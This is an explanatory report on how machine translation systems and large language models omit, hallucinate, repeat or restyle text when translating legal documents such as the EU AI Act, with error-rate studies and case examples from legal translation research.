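# Machine Translation Errors in Multilingual AI Regulation and Legal Texts

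## How machines translate and what legal texts require

Machine translation is translation by software, whether or not a person checks the result. AI regulation involves translation at many stages. The European Union published its AI Act, which regulates the development, sale and use of AI systems, in all its official languages in July 2024. Companies elsewhere read that law, and the AI laws of other countries, in languages the legislators never used. Authorities that investigate a foreign company may receive manuals and records that their staff cannot read without help. Software now does part of the translation at each of these stages, and a small mistake can have a large legal effect. For example, a missing "not" can turn a ban into a duty. People make such mistakes too, and a reader who finds an error in a published law usually cannot tell from the error alone whether a person or software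 made it.

Legal translators use machine translation widely. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Fernando Prieto Ramos of 474 respondents at 24 institutions, which put the uptake of neural machine translation for legal work at about 80%. The figure for freelance translators in the UK was 41%, from a sample of only 32. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, 33% of whom had used machine translation at work. Some of these users worked in legal and police services, and few had any formal training.

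### From source sentence to target sentence

A neural machine translation system is a neural network trained specifically to translate. Examples include DeepL's classic model, Google Translate and the European Commission's eTranslation. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose text model that can translate when asked.

The neural translation system learns from sentences that people have already translated, paired with their originals. A good deal of this material comes from the EU and the United Nations, as Killman, in *Machine translation and legal terminology*, notes, so the systems train on plenty of legal prose. To translate a new sentence, one part of the network, the encoder, first converts the source into numbers that represent each word together with its surroundings. Another part, the decoder, then builds the target sentence one word (or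 piece of a word) at a time. At each step a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter most for the next target word, and the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It adds a likely one and repeats the cycle until it reaches an end marker. The probability of a whole translation is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | source, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

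When a system translates "The provider shall keep records" into French, it should give "devrait" (should) a low probability after "Le fournisseur" and "tient" (keeps) a high one, because French statutes put duties in the present tense. The formula does not require each part of the source to have a counterpart in the translation, which is one reason these systems can leave things out.

A large language model also generates text piece by piece according to probabilities, but its training and input differ. Developers train it to continue text of every sort, and *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes an ability to translate that emerges even without explicit training on sentence pairs. The prevailing hypothesis is that this ability comes from translated sentences that appear incidentally throughout the training text. The user supplies an instruction and the source text, and the model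 adds the translation piece by piece, each time continuing from the instruction, the source and the translation so far.

A language model can be given a whole document to translate at once. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of WMT, the field's yearly competition, gave each language model the full document first in 2025 and went paragraph by paragraph only if that failed. Having the full document is an advantage in legal translation, since a definition in Article 3 may govern a word in Article 26. More elaborate systems translate the same passage several times. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models produce and refine candidate translations, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

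Large language models now translate general text better than dedicated translation systems, though not in every language. In Kocmi and colleagues' automatic scores for English to Czech, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked above all the online translation services. For English to Bhojpuri, a language with few digital resources, one online service ranked above GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Systems have improved since, and the best have mostly "solved" an older test set, WMT24++, according to *North Small Translate* (2026). But the texts in Kocmi and colleagues' 2025 test were news commentary, social media posts, speeches and literature, so a high rank is weak evidence that a system can translate a statute well. The distinction between the two kinds of system is also fading. For example, *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) presents a dedicated translation system built on a large language model.

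Legal translators still tend to use neural engines and language models for different jobs. Biel reports that they mostly take their drafts from neural engines and use language models to look up terms, rephrase a sentence or get the gist of a text. Drafting with language models is more common among translators who know both the subject and the technology well. The commercial pressure comes from clients, who want faster and cheaper work but still expect the quality of a human translation.

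### What a legal text demands

A translator of laws mostly cannot vary the wording for style, as a translator of magazine articles can, because courts and officials attach consequences to the exact words. This is clearest with deontic wording, which creates duties, permissions and prohibitions. Under the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the institutions' drafting manual, the operative articles of a binding act generally use "shall" in English, where French uses the present tense. A non-binding act must avoid imperative forms. A word-for-word translation from French can therefore turn a duty ("the provider shall inform") into a description ("the provider informs"), and carelessly using "should" can turn it into advice.

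Drafters must use one term for each concept and keep to a defined term throughout the act, without substituting synonyms. A passage that repeats an existing law must also repeat its wording, so the guide requires drafters to flag such passages for translators. Many terms also belong to one legal system. Killman gives the example of "larceny" in US law, which is often "hurto" in Spanish but "robo" when the thief forces a way into a building or vehicle.

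Conditions and exceptions often depend on very small words, such as "only". In the European Commission's *English Style Guide* (2023), a council that "proposed only the construction" of a bypass did not propose its maintenance, whereas if "only the council proposed" it, nobody else did. Grammar can also make the scope of a rule unclear. "Public parks and hospitals" leaves open whether private hospitals count, so the European Union's guide recommends "public parks and public hospitals". Legal drafters repeat words like this on purpose, and a translation that removes the repetition can bring the ambiguity back. The wording also determines who must comply. "Every company shall keep a register" binds companies, while "Member States shall ensure that every company keeps a register" binds governments.

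Legal texts also require the right register, meaning the level of formality and the conventions of a type of text. Choosing "thereof" over "of it" makes little difference, but some formal words have distinct meanings. "Hereinafter" means from this point on in the text, while "hereafter" means from now on in time. Killman ran an article of the Mexican Civil Code through DeepL and Google Translate, and in both versions a judge's ruling "destroyed" the effects of a void act, where a professional translator had written "abolished". A reader can work out what the machine versions mean, but the wording does not fit the legal register.

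An invented clause brings most of these demands together:

> A provider shall not release a high-risk system unless an assessor has approved that system under Article 9 within the previous 12 months.

An omission is source content missing from the translation, from a single "not" to a whole clause. A hallucination is text in the translation that has no basis in the source. A repetition error is a hallucination in which the system repeats words that the source does not repeat. The following examples show how these and some other errors would change the clause.

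| Error | The clause afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of "not" | A provider shall release a high-risk system unless an assessor has approved that system … | The ban becomes a duty to release systems that nobody has approved. |
| Omission of the exception | A provider shall not release a high-risk system. | The ban becomes absolute, and approval no longer helps. |
| Repetition error | … unless an assessor and an assessor have approved that system … | The text is clumsy at best. At worst it seems to demand two approvals. |
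| Register shift | Providers shouldn't put out a high-risk system unless an assessor has okayed it … | "Put out" and "okayed" only sound wrong, but "shouldn't" weakens the ban to advice. |
| Wrong term | A provider shall not sell a high-risk system unless … | A provider may now give an unapproved system away. |
| Wrong party | A deployer shall not release a high-risk system unless … | The ban moves from the company behind the system to the business that uses it. |

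Every error here except the repetition is clearly critical, because it changes a right, a duty, a number, a party or a condition. Changing 12 months to 12 years would also be critical. Some of these errors are harder to spot than others. An attentive reader will probably notice the missing "not" because it makes the sentence absurd. The version without the exception reads well and is shorter and clearer than the original. The versions with "sell" and "deployer" also read well, so a reader can find these three errors only by comparing the translation with the source.

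### Counting errors and correcting them

To compare translations, many researchers count such errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators highlight the faulty words and label each error by type and severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) lists seven broad types, including terminology, style, and accuracy, which covers omissions, additions and mistranslations. An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so the instructions in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) allow annotators to mark the missing words in the source.

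The marks then become a score. Organisations choose their own penalties. With the weights in *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 10:

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / length of the text

If length is counted in words, a 1,000-word translation whose only error is a missing "not" scores 0.99, the same as one whose only errors are ten misplaced commas. Scoring them equally may be sensible for a shop's product descriptions, but not for a statute. Lommel and colleagues add that, in practice, errors are spread unevenly through a text, so a sample can miss the bad page, and a stable score requires a sample of more than 200 sentences. Trained linguists also disagree about where an error in a single sentence begins and ends, and how serious it is. A good average score is therefore weak evidence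 that any particular clause is translated correctly.

A scheme from Geneva fits legal work better. Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, lists 14 error types, with separate entries for omission, opposite meaning, incorrect data, register and inconsistent terms. Penalties run from 1 to 5 points, and a critical error can disqualify the whole text regardless of its average. His examples include two errors that he does not attribute to software. In one, $870,941 in interest became 870.94 million dollars in Spanish. In the other, a definition of entities "organised on a for-profit basis" was translated to mean the opposite.

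Post-editing is the correction of machine output by a human translator. Full post-editing aims to match human work, while light post-editing aims for a usable text. According to Biel, translators at international institutions post-edit selectively, particularly when a text will be legally binding, and rely first on translation memories, which are databases of earlier approved translations. Because post-editors must be able to read the target language, people translating into a language they do not know can only choose whether to send the raw output, as Carpuat and colleagues point out.

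### What the translation is for

The harm a translation error causes depends on how the translation is used. Some translations are meant to be authentic texts, which have legal force themselves. All the official language versions of the AI Act are authentic, and EU law treats them as equivalent originals, as Yesiltuna (2026) explains in a post for the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. An error in one of these versions remains part of the law until the institutions publish a corrigendum, the official notice that corrects a published act.

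Far more often, a translation only informs a reader. CDBF's *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, a Swiss legal commentary from June 2025, helps companies work out their duties under the AI Act. Its English page is labelled "Translated by DeepL". An error there does not change the law, but a company may rely on it and do the wrong thing.

Translations also serve as evidence or as compliance documents, for example when an investigator reads seized e-mails or a company gives an authority its technical documentation. Here an error distorts the facts to which someone applies the law. A translation can also move from one use to another without a new check, as when a compliance officer pastes a foreign statute into a free tool to get the gist and later copies a sentence of the result into the company's manual.

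### Why AI rules are exposed

Duties under the AI Act depend on defined roles. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, publishes a table that defines a provider roughly as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". It defines a deployer as a party that uses a system under its authority, except for purely personal activity. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act also defines authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and uses "operator" as the collective term. A translation that confuses two of these terms assigns one company's obligations to another.

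The Act uses words that are new to law. "Deployer" was absent from the Commission's proposal. Parliament substituted it for "user", and according to Yesiltuna, EU legislation had used it only once before, in a non-binding recital on payment services. The language versions translate it differently: Italian borrowed "deployer", French coined "déployeur", Spanish uses "responsable del despliegue", and Dutch uses "gebruiksverantwoordelijke", modelled on its word for a data controller. Killman notes that neural systems translate rare words less reliably, and training data that predate the Act will contain hardly any of these pairings.

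The Act's German text translates "deployer" as "Betreiber", an ordinary word for an operator, and the Act's broader term "operator" as "Akteur". A translator or machine that used the everyday German word for "operator" would write "Betreiber", and a rule for everyone in the supply chain would then bind only deployers. This error is inferred from the vocabulary, not a recorded case, and a system that can draw on the Act's German text may well avoid it. But the wrong version would be fluent, grammatical German, with a term from the Act where a reader expects one.

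## How translation systems come to omit, repeat and restyle text

A translation system can drop the exception from a clause about high-risk AI systems even when it is working normally. It generates probable text, and a sentence with a clause missing is often more probable than the complete one. Repetitions and changes of register also result from the way the software ordinarily chooses words. Large language models also fail in other ways, because they can do more with a text than translate it.

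### Why a shorter translation can win

A neural system scores a candidate translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Each probability is below 1, so every additional word lowers the score, even if the word is correct. Suppose the complete translation has twelve words, each with a probability of 0.8. Another candidate skips a clause and has only eight words, seven at 0.8 and one at 0.5, where it jumps ahead. The incomplete translation scores about 0.10, higher than the complete one at about 0.07.

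| Candidate | Product of the probabilities | Average log-probability per word |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, 12 words | 0.8¹² ≈ 0.069 | −0.223 |
| Clause skipped, 8 words | 0.8⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 0.105 | −0.282 |

The product of the probabilities is about 1.5 times higher for the shorter candidate. Length normalisation, a common remedy, divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of words. The complete translation then scores higher, at −0.223 compared with −0.282 for the shorter candidate.

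The same arithmetic is less likely to make a system omit a single word. If "not" has a probability of 0.8 as the next word, a translation that leaves it out avoids one factor of 0.8 but must continue with a word whose probability is at most 0.2. So the bias towards short translations mainly explains missing clauses. A system that drops a "not" probably gave it a low probability, which might happen in a sentence with several negations.

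*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how strong the bias toward short translations is. Neural systems normally use beam search, which extends a handful of the best partial translations word by word and discards the rest, so it can miss the translation with the highest score. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a slower search that always finds it, and used it to translate 2,169 sentences of English news into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty, containing only an end marker. For sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), it was empty almost every time. Beam search with ten candidates missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences, including every sentence for which that translation was empty, so its errors kept the system from returning empty translations.

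Better searching therefore made the translations worse. When beam search considered more candidates, it missed the top score slightly less often, but its output became too short. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern, with quality highest at around ten candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty output by requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, but many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 30% to 50% as long. Length normalisation corrected the lengths, but the highest-scoring translations were still slightly worse than those from plain beam search. A translation of the right length can still leave out one clause and pad another.

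The systems came to prefer empty translations even though their training data contained none. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of this bias to label smoothing, a training technique that makes a system less confident. The technique lowers the probability of each correct word by about five percentage points. This hardly matters for one word, but if the probability of each of twelve words falls from 0.85 to 0.80, the score of the whole translation roughly halves, from 0.142 to 0.069.

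These experiments used systems from 2018 to 2020. At its most predictable setting, a large language model picks the most likely next word each time without comparing whole sentences, so long and short candidates do not compete in this way. When Stahlberg and Byrne also tried word-by-word choice on their neural system, it produced no empty translations, and its output was not too short on average. But language models still omit words. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), a controlled test of translation by formal grammar, the most frequent errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 were omitting words, using the wrong vocabulary and copying source words unchanged.

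### What one missing letter can do

Omissions can also begin with a damaged source. Older laws and seized papers often reach a translation system as scans, and the software that reads scans sometimes loses a letter. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, tested the effect on small neural systems they trained on United Nations documents, in both directions between English and Chinese. From 2,000 test sentences, they kept those that a system translated well, with a score above 0.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 1. They deleted one character at a time, translated every damaged version, and inspected by hand each translation that scored below 0.1, then did the same with whole words.

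| Source | What they deleted | The Chinese output, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Residential institutions: services for children | the "R" | Services for children |
| Maternal breastfeeding | the "M" | Financing of UN peacekeeping operations |
| Christian Peace Action Groups | the space after "Peace" | "Christian Peaction Groups", left in English |
| Occupational health and occupational risks | the "l" in "health" | Occupational ethics and occupational dangers |

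Such errors were rare. An English-to-Chinese system trained on a million sentences made 18 severe errors on 14,722 damaged versions, or 0.12%. Ten of these outputs were copied English, five had lost part of the text and three were unrelated to the source. Across all settings, the rate ranged from 0.007% (one error in 14,031 versions) to 0.32%, which occurred when whole words were deleted. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate in every setting. But it raised the number of copied outputs from 10 to 33 when single characters were missing from the English, because the larger training set contained more names that human translators had left in English.

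These rates understate the errors that could matter in legal texts. Shi and colleagues did not count a changed word, such as "ethics" for "health", as severe, and 78 more outputs in the first experiment contained one. Counting them would raise the rate from 0.12% to 0.65%, though not every changed word would matter in a law. The method also misses small errors in long sentences. If a 40-word sentence loses only its "not", it still overlaps almost completely with the human translation, so its score does not fall below 0.1 and nobody inspects it. On the other hand, all four examples in the table are headings of a few words, where one letter is a large part of the input. A full sentence gives the system more context to help it recover.

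### Loops and detached text

Usually the source text guides the decoder from one word to the next. If the source's influence weakens, the decoder mostly continues its own text, and a phrase that has just occurred twice is likely to occur again. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, until the output reaches a length limit. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that correctly translated a sentence about a hotel near Guomao metro station into Chinese, and then added the second character of "Guomao" over and over.

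A weak connection to the source can also produce fluent text about something else, like the peacekeeping budget above. Researchers call this a detached hallucination, and they call a loop an oscillatory hallucination. The earliest experiments, from 2018, provoked hallucinations by making small changes to the source text, such as adding spelling mistakes. Later researchers looked for hallucinations in translations of clean text. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), professional translators labelled the output of a German–English system. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) reports that this collection of 3,415 translations contains 218 detached hallucinations and 86 oscillatory ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) divides detached hallucinations into those with no support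 in the source and those in which a large part has no support.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* acknowledges that translators can confirm that an output is unrelated to its source, but not that the network ignored the source while producing it. Hallucinations and omissions do not always occur together. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), annotators found 80 incomplete translations and 111 detached from the source in an English–Chinese test set, but 17 incomplete and 189 detached in a German–English one. Annotated examples were scarce for years, as Dale, Voita and colleagues point out in *HalOmi*, which labels hallucinations and omissions separately in 18 translation directions. *HAT*, by Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), has since provided 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, with hallucinations marked by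 professional translators.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the language. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mainly for languages with little training data and for translation out of English. Translating an AI law from English into a small language meets both conditions, although systems have improved a lot since 2023.

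Language models still produce loops. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found a substantial number among the hallucinations it collected. A simple program can catch many of them by counting the most frequent phrase in the translation and flagging the translation if that phrase is much rarer in the source. The comparison with the source is essential for laws, since drafters repeat words on purpose. The paper also found that quotation marks in the source triggered hallucinations in some language pairs but not in others. Many statutes put each defined term in quotation marks, so this effect would be worth testing on legal text.

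### When a language model does something other than translate

A neural translation system can only translate, however badly, whereas a language model can continue a text in several plausible ways, of which translation is only one. *Finding the Translation Switch* searched a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, for the internal features that start a translation. Before any features were changed, the model hallucinated on 19% of test sentences from English to Chinese and 42% from English to Arabic, where hallucination includes output in the wrong language, empty output and repetition of the English source. Strengthening a single feature cut these rates to 10% and 29%. Switching off a group of such features in one layer raised the English-to-Chinese rate by 48 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model has to "switch on" translation and sometimes fails to. Because the model is very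 small, its hallucination rates are no guide to those of leading models.

When a model translates into the wrong language, it is usually a related one. Wu and colleagues found output in Spanish when the instruction specified Portuguese, and in Chinese when it specified Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A reader of the target language will notice this at once, but an automated process that translates documents in bulk may not detect it.

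A model may also respond to the text instead of translating it. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) checked a set of questions for AI agents that others had translated by machine. One question that should have been translated into German came out in Italian, with the answer ("Honolulu, Quincy") already filled in. Laws rarely contain questions, but regulators' questionnaires and compliance forms consist of them, and a model that answered them while translating would attribute to a company answers it never gave.

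Invented details are harder to detect. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the English speaker "got" a television box for upstairs, but in the Chinese translation the speaker bought it on Tmall, an online shop. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes such additions as perfectly fluent, with most of the surrounding text still faithful to the source. If a model added a supplier's name to a technical file in the same way, a reader could not detect the addition from the translation alone.

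A model may condense a long document when translating it. Its training text includes summaries and explanatory notes as well as translations, so a shorter restatement is a plausible continuation. It is hard to tell from hallucination tests how often this happens. Wu and colleagues found that hallucinations became more frequent as texts grew beyond 500 characters, and they suggest that the model's attention drifts away from the source. But they count only untranslated text, the wrong language, invented additions and repetition. Because they don't count omissions, a good summary in the right language would pass as a faithful translation.

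### What a hallucination rate of 33% to 58% measures

In the same work, Wu and colleagues, of Alibaba and Tianjin University, tested 17 language models in 11 language pairs, using only texts that had already caused a hallucination. Sixteen of the models hallucinated on between 33% and nearly 58% of these texts, and a small model from ByteDance did so on 84%. These rates therefore do not measure how often the models hallucinate on ordinary texts.

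The researchers chose sentences that had already caused hallucinations because leading models had hallucination rates at or near zero on older tests. They began with 370,000 English sentences for each of the 11 target languages, 4.07 million in total, taken from competition material and web pages. Four commercial models translated all of them, producing about 16 million translations, which three other models judged. Linguists checked the translations that at least two judges flagged as hallucinations, and 5,435 cases remained. The 17 models then translated only the source texts of those cases, so the results don't show how often the models hallucinate on ordinary text.

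About one in 3,000 of the original 16 million translations, or 0.03%, contained a confirmed hallucination. The lowest rate on the selected texts was 33%, about a thousand times higher. The judges must have missed some cases, so 0.03% is probably too low for those four models. Even so, the rate Wu and colleagues report for the unselected material never exceeded about 0.24%, and it reached that level only in texts of fewer than 50 characters. An ordinary document is much closer to the unselected material than to the selected texts. The number of confirmed cases also varied widely by language, with 1,025 in Portuguese and 51 in Chinese.

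Difficult inputs lower the quality of good systems in other tests too. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite ordinary English texts up to ten times, using each translation to try to make the next one worse. An automatic estimate of translation quality fell from about 90 out of 100 to 68, and to 45 when the model could invent its own text. The rewritten texts had rarer words and more complicated sentences. Statutes have both, so an error rate measured on web pages may be too low for them. But translation systems also train on a lot of legal prose, which should help. Only tests on legal documents can show which effect is larger.

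### Drift towards the commonest wording

A source sentence often leaves the register of its translation open. English "you", for example, can be "du" or "Sie" in German. If nothing else in the text settles the choice, the system gives a higher probability to the form that was more common in similar training sentences. A decoder that always picks the most likely word then uses that form more often than the training data does. If 60% of comparable training sentences have "must" and 40% have "shall", the output will have "must" every time.

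The surrounding text changes these odds. A nearby "Member States" or "pursuant to Article 9" should make "shall" more likely, because these expressions occur together in the EU legislation the system was trained on. A whole statute should therefore keep its register better than a single sentence pasted into a free tool, because the sentence may contain no such phrases.

The clearest measurement of this drift concerns dialect. One task at the 2025 WMT competition was to translate English into Egyptian Arabic. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) estimates that 60% of the translations came out in Modern Standard Arabic, which is more formal and has more text to train on. Drift can therefore also make a text more formal. Kim and colleagues found the same in German, where the machine translation addressed an AI assistant with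 the formal "Sie". It also called the solutions of a mathematical problem "Antworten" (answers) instead of the usual "Lösungen".

Translation systems can also change names and terms. In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), a system translated "General Motors" as "General Motors company", probably because the longer form was common in its training data. This is harmless in a news story, but in an AI law the same tendency could turn "provider" into the more familiar "service provider", and a reader might then look for the definition of a service provider in another act.

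Literal translation counters this drift but causes other problems. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan et al., 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior professional translators. GPT-4 produced about as many over-literal or unnatural phrases as the junior translators, and the two more experienced groups produced significantly fewer. A literal translation keeps the structure of the source, which may be what a lawyer wants, but it also brings back the problem of French duties written in the present tense.

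Annotators probably cannot count register errors reliably. Almaghout and colleagues compared the marks that different annotators made on the same translations, using a score on which 1 means full agreement. Register errors scored 0.00 in one collection and 0.05 in another. Omissions scored 0.36 and 0.24, which is also low but shows some agreement. The register category in these schemes mostly covers formality, such as an informal pronoun, so annotators would probably mark the "destroyed" effects in Killman's example as awkward style or mistranslation.

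### How often each kind of error occurs

Mistranslation is by far the most common accuracy error. Almaghout and colleagues collected annotations of translated web texts in 70 language pairs, most translated by machines and some by people. Mistranslation was the most frequent type of error, followed by awkward style, grammar, omission, spelling, addition, punctuation and register. Mistranslation was also the most frequent error in the 1,600 sentences that Yan and colleagues studied, both for GPT-4 and for human translators at every level. Addition was among the five most frequent errors for the senior translators, but neither addition nor omission was among the top five for GPT-4. An unexplained extra phrase in a legal text is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

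Omissions are also small as a share of the text. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) report that annotators had marked about 0.2% of the characters as omissions in one language pair and 1.1% in another, in system output from the 2024 WMT competition. At the higher rate, a regulation of 60,000 characters would lose about 660, the length of a paragraph. But the amount of missing text is a poor guide to the legal damage, because omitting the word "not" can reverse a duty, while a recital can lose a whole sentence without changing anybody's duties.

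None of these counts gives the rate of critical errors, because the annotators were not asked whether a right or a duty had changed. It is still useful to see what a low rate would mean for a whole law. Assume one critical error per 1,000 sentences, and a law of 2,000 sentences. The chance that a given sentence is free of critical errors is 0.999, so the chance of at least one critical error in the law is:

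1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If a system translates 99.9% of sentences without a critical error, a 2,000-sentence text has an 86% chance of containing at least one critical error and will contain two on average. At one critical error per 10,000 sentences, the chance is still 18%. Reducing it to below 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 39,000 sentences.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but in a law they often will not be. A system that gets a defined term wrong may do so in every article that uses it. If critical errors always came in groups of four, the average would still be two per law, but the chance that a law had any would fall to 39%, and each law with errors would have at least four.

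## Errors that translators found in machine-translated legal documents

Since 2018, translators and translation scholars have marked errors in machine translations of contracts, court documents and part of a statute. They found wrong legal terms in every sample. Omissions were much less common, though some changed a rule, and repetition errors seem to have been rarer still. Most of the samples are only a few pages long and none is an AI law, so they are better evidence of which mistakes systems make than of how often they make them.

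### Neural systems from 2018 to 2023

Wiesmann (2019), in *Machine Translation in the Field of Law*, tested the widest range of documents. She used two systems to translate six Italian texts, about 9,900 words in all, into German. The texts were an excerpt from a law, a legal essay, a civil judgment, a statement of claim, a contract for the sale of property and a power of attorney. The systems were DeepL and MateCat, a translators' workbench that at the time combined DeepL with Google's and Microsoft's engines. She ran the test in January and May 2018 and saw no clear trend between the two dates. Working alone, she graded each sentence from 0 to 3 for how much sense the German made, and again for how closely it matched the Italian. The results for matching were always worse, so some of the German made sense but differed in meaning from the Italian.

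DeepL did comparatively well on the essay, the law and the statement of claim. These three texts had the shortest sentences, averaging 24 to 41 words compared with 103 in the power of attorney, even though a readability program had rated the essay and the law as the hardest of the six texts. Long sentences may therefore cause more trouble than difficult vocabulary, although six texts are too few to be sure. Wiesmann also blames the formulas and abbreviations in the other three texts.

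One abbreviation led to an invented citation. The Italian judgment referred to "art. 214 c.p.c.", an article of the code of civil procedure. The system treated the full stop after "art." as the end of the sentence, cutting off the article number. It then completed the phrase with Article 81(1) of the EC Treaty and started a new sentence with "214 c.p.c." Article 81(1) was the EU's ban on cartels, and many translated EU documents cite it, so the system probably reproduced a common phrase from its training data. Looking up the citation would quickly reveal the error, but someone reading only for the gist may not do so.

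Vigier-Moreno and Pérez-Macías (2022), in *Assessing neural machine translation of court documents*, counted the errors in four English machine translations of an 876-word Spanish court order. They produced the translations in April 2021 with Google Translate, eTranslation, and DeepL's American and British settings. The order keeps a man accused of a killing in custody until his trial, and EU law entitles such a defendant to a translation. They found 37 errors in DeepL's American version, 44 in its British version, 71 in eTranslation's output and 72 in Google's. They rated 132 of the 224 errors as major, meaning that the error could mislead the reader or was in an important place.

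Half of the errors concerned terminology. The Spanish word for this kind of court order, "auto", also means "car", and eTranslation and Google both chose "car". That mistake is comical and does little harm. DeepL's British English version called the order a "prison sentence", which is more dangerous because a defendant could think a court had already convicted him. eTranslation once translated "investigado", the person under investigation, as "investigator".

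Quinci and Pontrandolfo (2023), in *Testing neural machine translation against different levels of specialisation*, compared DeepL's translations of three English documents into Spanish and Italian: a power of attorney (531 words), a Texas appeal judgment (2,559 words) and an agreement to buy a company's shares (8,830 words). They checked only 101 terms and phrases, chosen because they expected them to be difficult. They judged the translations separately and then reconciled their verdicts.

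The results depended heavily on the language. In the Texas judgment, more than 57% of the Spanish solutions were acceptable, while 51.5% of the Italian ones were unacceptable. The researchers suggest that DeepL had more Spanish training material, because American authorities translate many legal documents for Spanish speakers. A good result in one language version of a law is therefore weak evidence about the others. In the power of attorney, the "attorney" is somebody who acts on another's behalf, in this case a Minnesota state official whom an insurer appoints. The Italian version used "avvocato", which makes the official the insurer's lawyer.

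### Court texts and newer systems

The largest legal sample is in Hemcinschi's doctoral thesis, *Quality Assessment of Machine Translation Output for Legal Texts* (2025). She used the free version of DeepL to translate four UK Supreme Court judgments, totalling 49,337 words, from English into Romanian. The cases concern an oil spill, the release of terrorist offenders on licence, VAT on a property sale and a trust over public land. She entered the text in pieces, so DeepL could not use a whole judgment as context, and she counted the errors by hand, using a word processor's search function to help.

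The average score was 86.25%, and three of the four judgments passed the quality threshold. The score covers only words that DeepL left untranslated and terms that were wrong or inconsistent, so a translation that omitted a whole sentence would lose no points for it. The score depends on the penalties Hemcinschi gave to each error, so it does not mean that about 14% of the text was wrong. Her list of problem terms is also useful because it includes "freehold", from property law, and the everyday word "site", as well as court terms such as "exchange of pleadings".

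The Finnish master's thesis *LLM-teknologiaa hyödyntävä kääntäminen* (Riihimäki, 2026) covers newer systems. On 11 January 2026, Riihimäki translated a German press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union into Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and with DeepL Next-Gen, a dedicated translation system that uses language-model technology. The press release has about 1,200 words and summarises a copyright judgment about a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track. It is a legal text that also has to be readable for the public, so the results may not hold for a statute.

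Riihimäki ran DeepL on its default settings, but she turned on ChatGPT's reasoning mode and gave it a long prompt. The prompt described ChatGPT as an experienced legal translator and told it to use established EU terms, keep them consistent and add nothing. She then divided the text into 40 segments and marked the errors using MQM, the scheme described earlier, with penalties of 1, 5 or 25 points.

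| | ChatGPT 5.2 | DeepL Next-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 96 | 85 |
| Major errors | 17 | 25 |
| Critical errors | 2 | 3 |
| All errors | 115 | 113 |
| Penalty points | 231 | 285 |

Both translations were fairly fluent, but neither was fit to publish as it stood. Most of the errors were small, such as using the loanword "sampling" where Finnish has its own form, "samplaus". The critical errors distorted the law, and in one, a missing focus particle (a word like "only" or "even") reversed the meaning of a legal rule. In a major error, a misplaced relative pronoun made a two-second fragment seem to come from the rights instead of the recording.

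Several mistakes would mislead a lawyer more than a general reader. DeepL translated "Rechtsstreit", which covers all kinds of legal proceedings, with a Finnish term for civil disputes only. It also gave Germany's Federal Court of Justice two different names in neighbouring segments, one of which wrongly suggests that it is the highest court in all matters. ChatGPT translated "Eingriff", here the infringement of a right, with an everyday word for interfering. It also left out the few words naming the court that the German judges had asked for a ruling.

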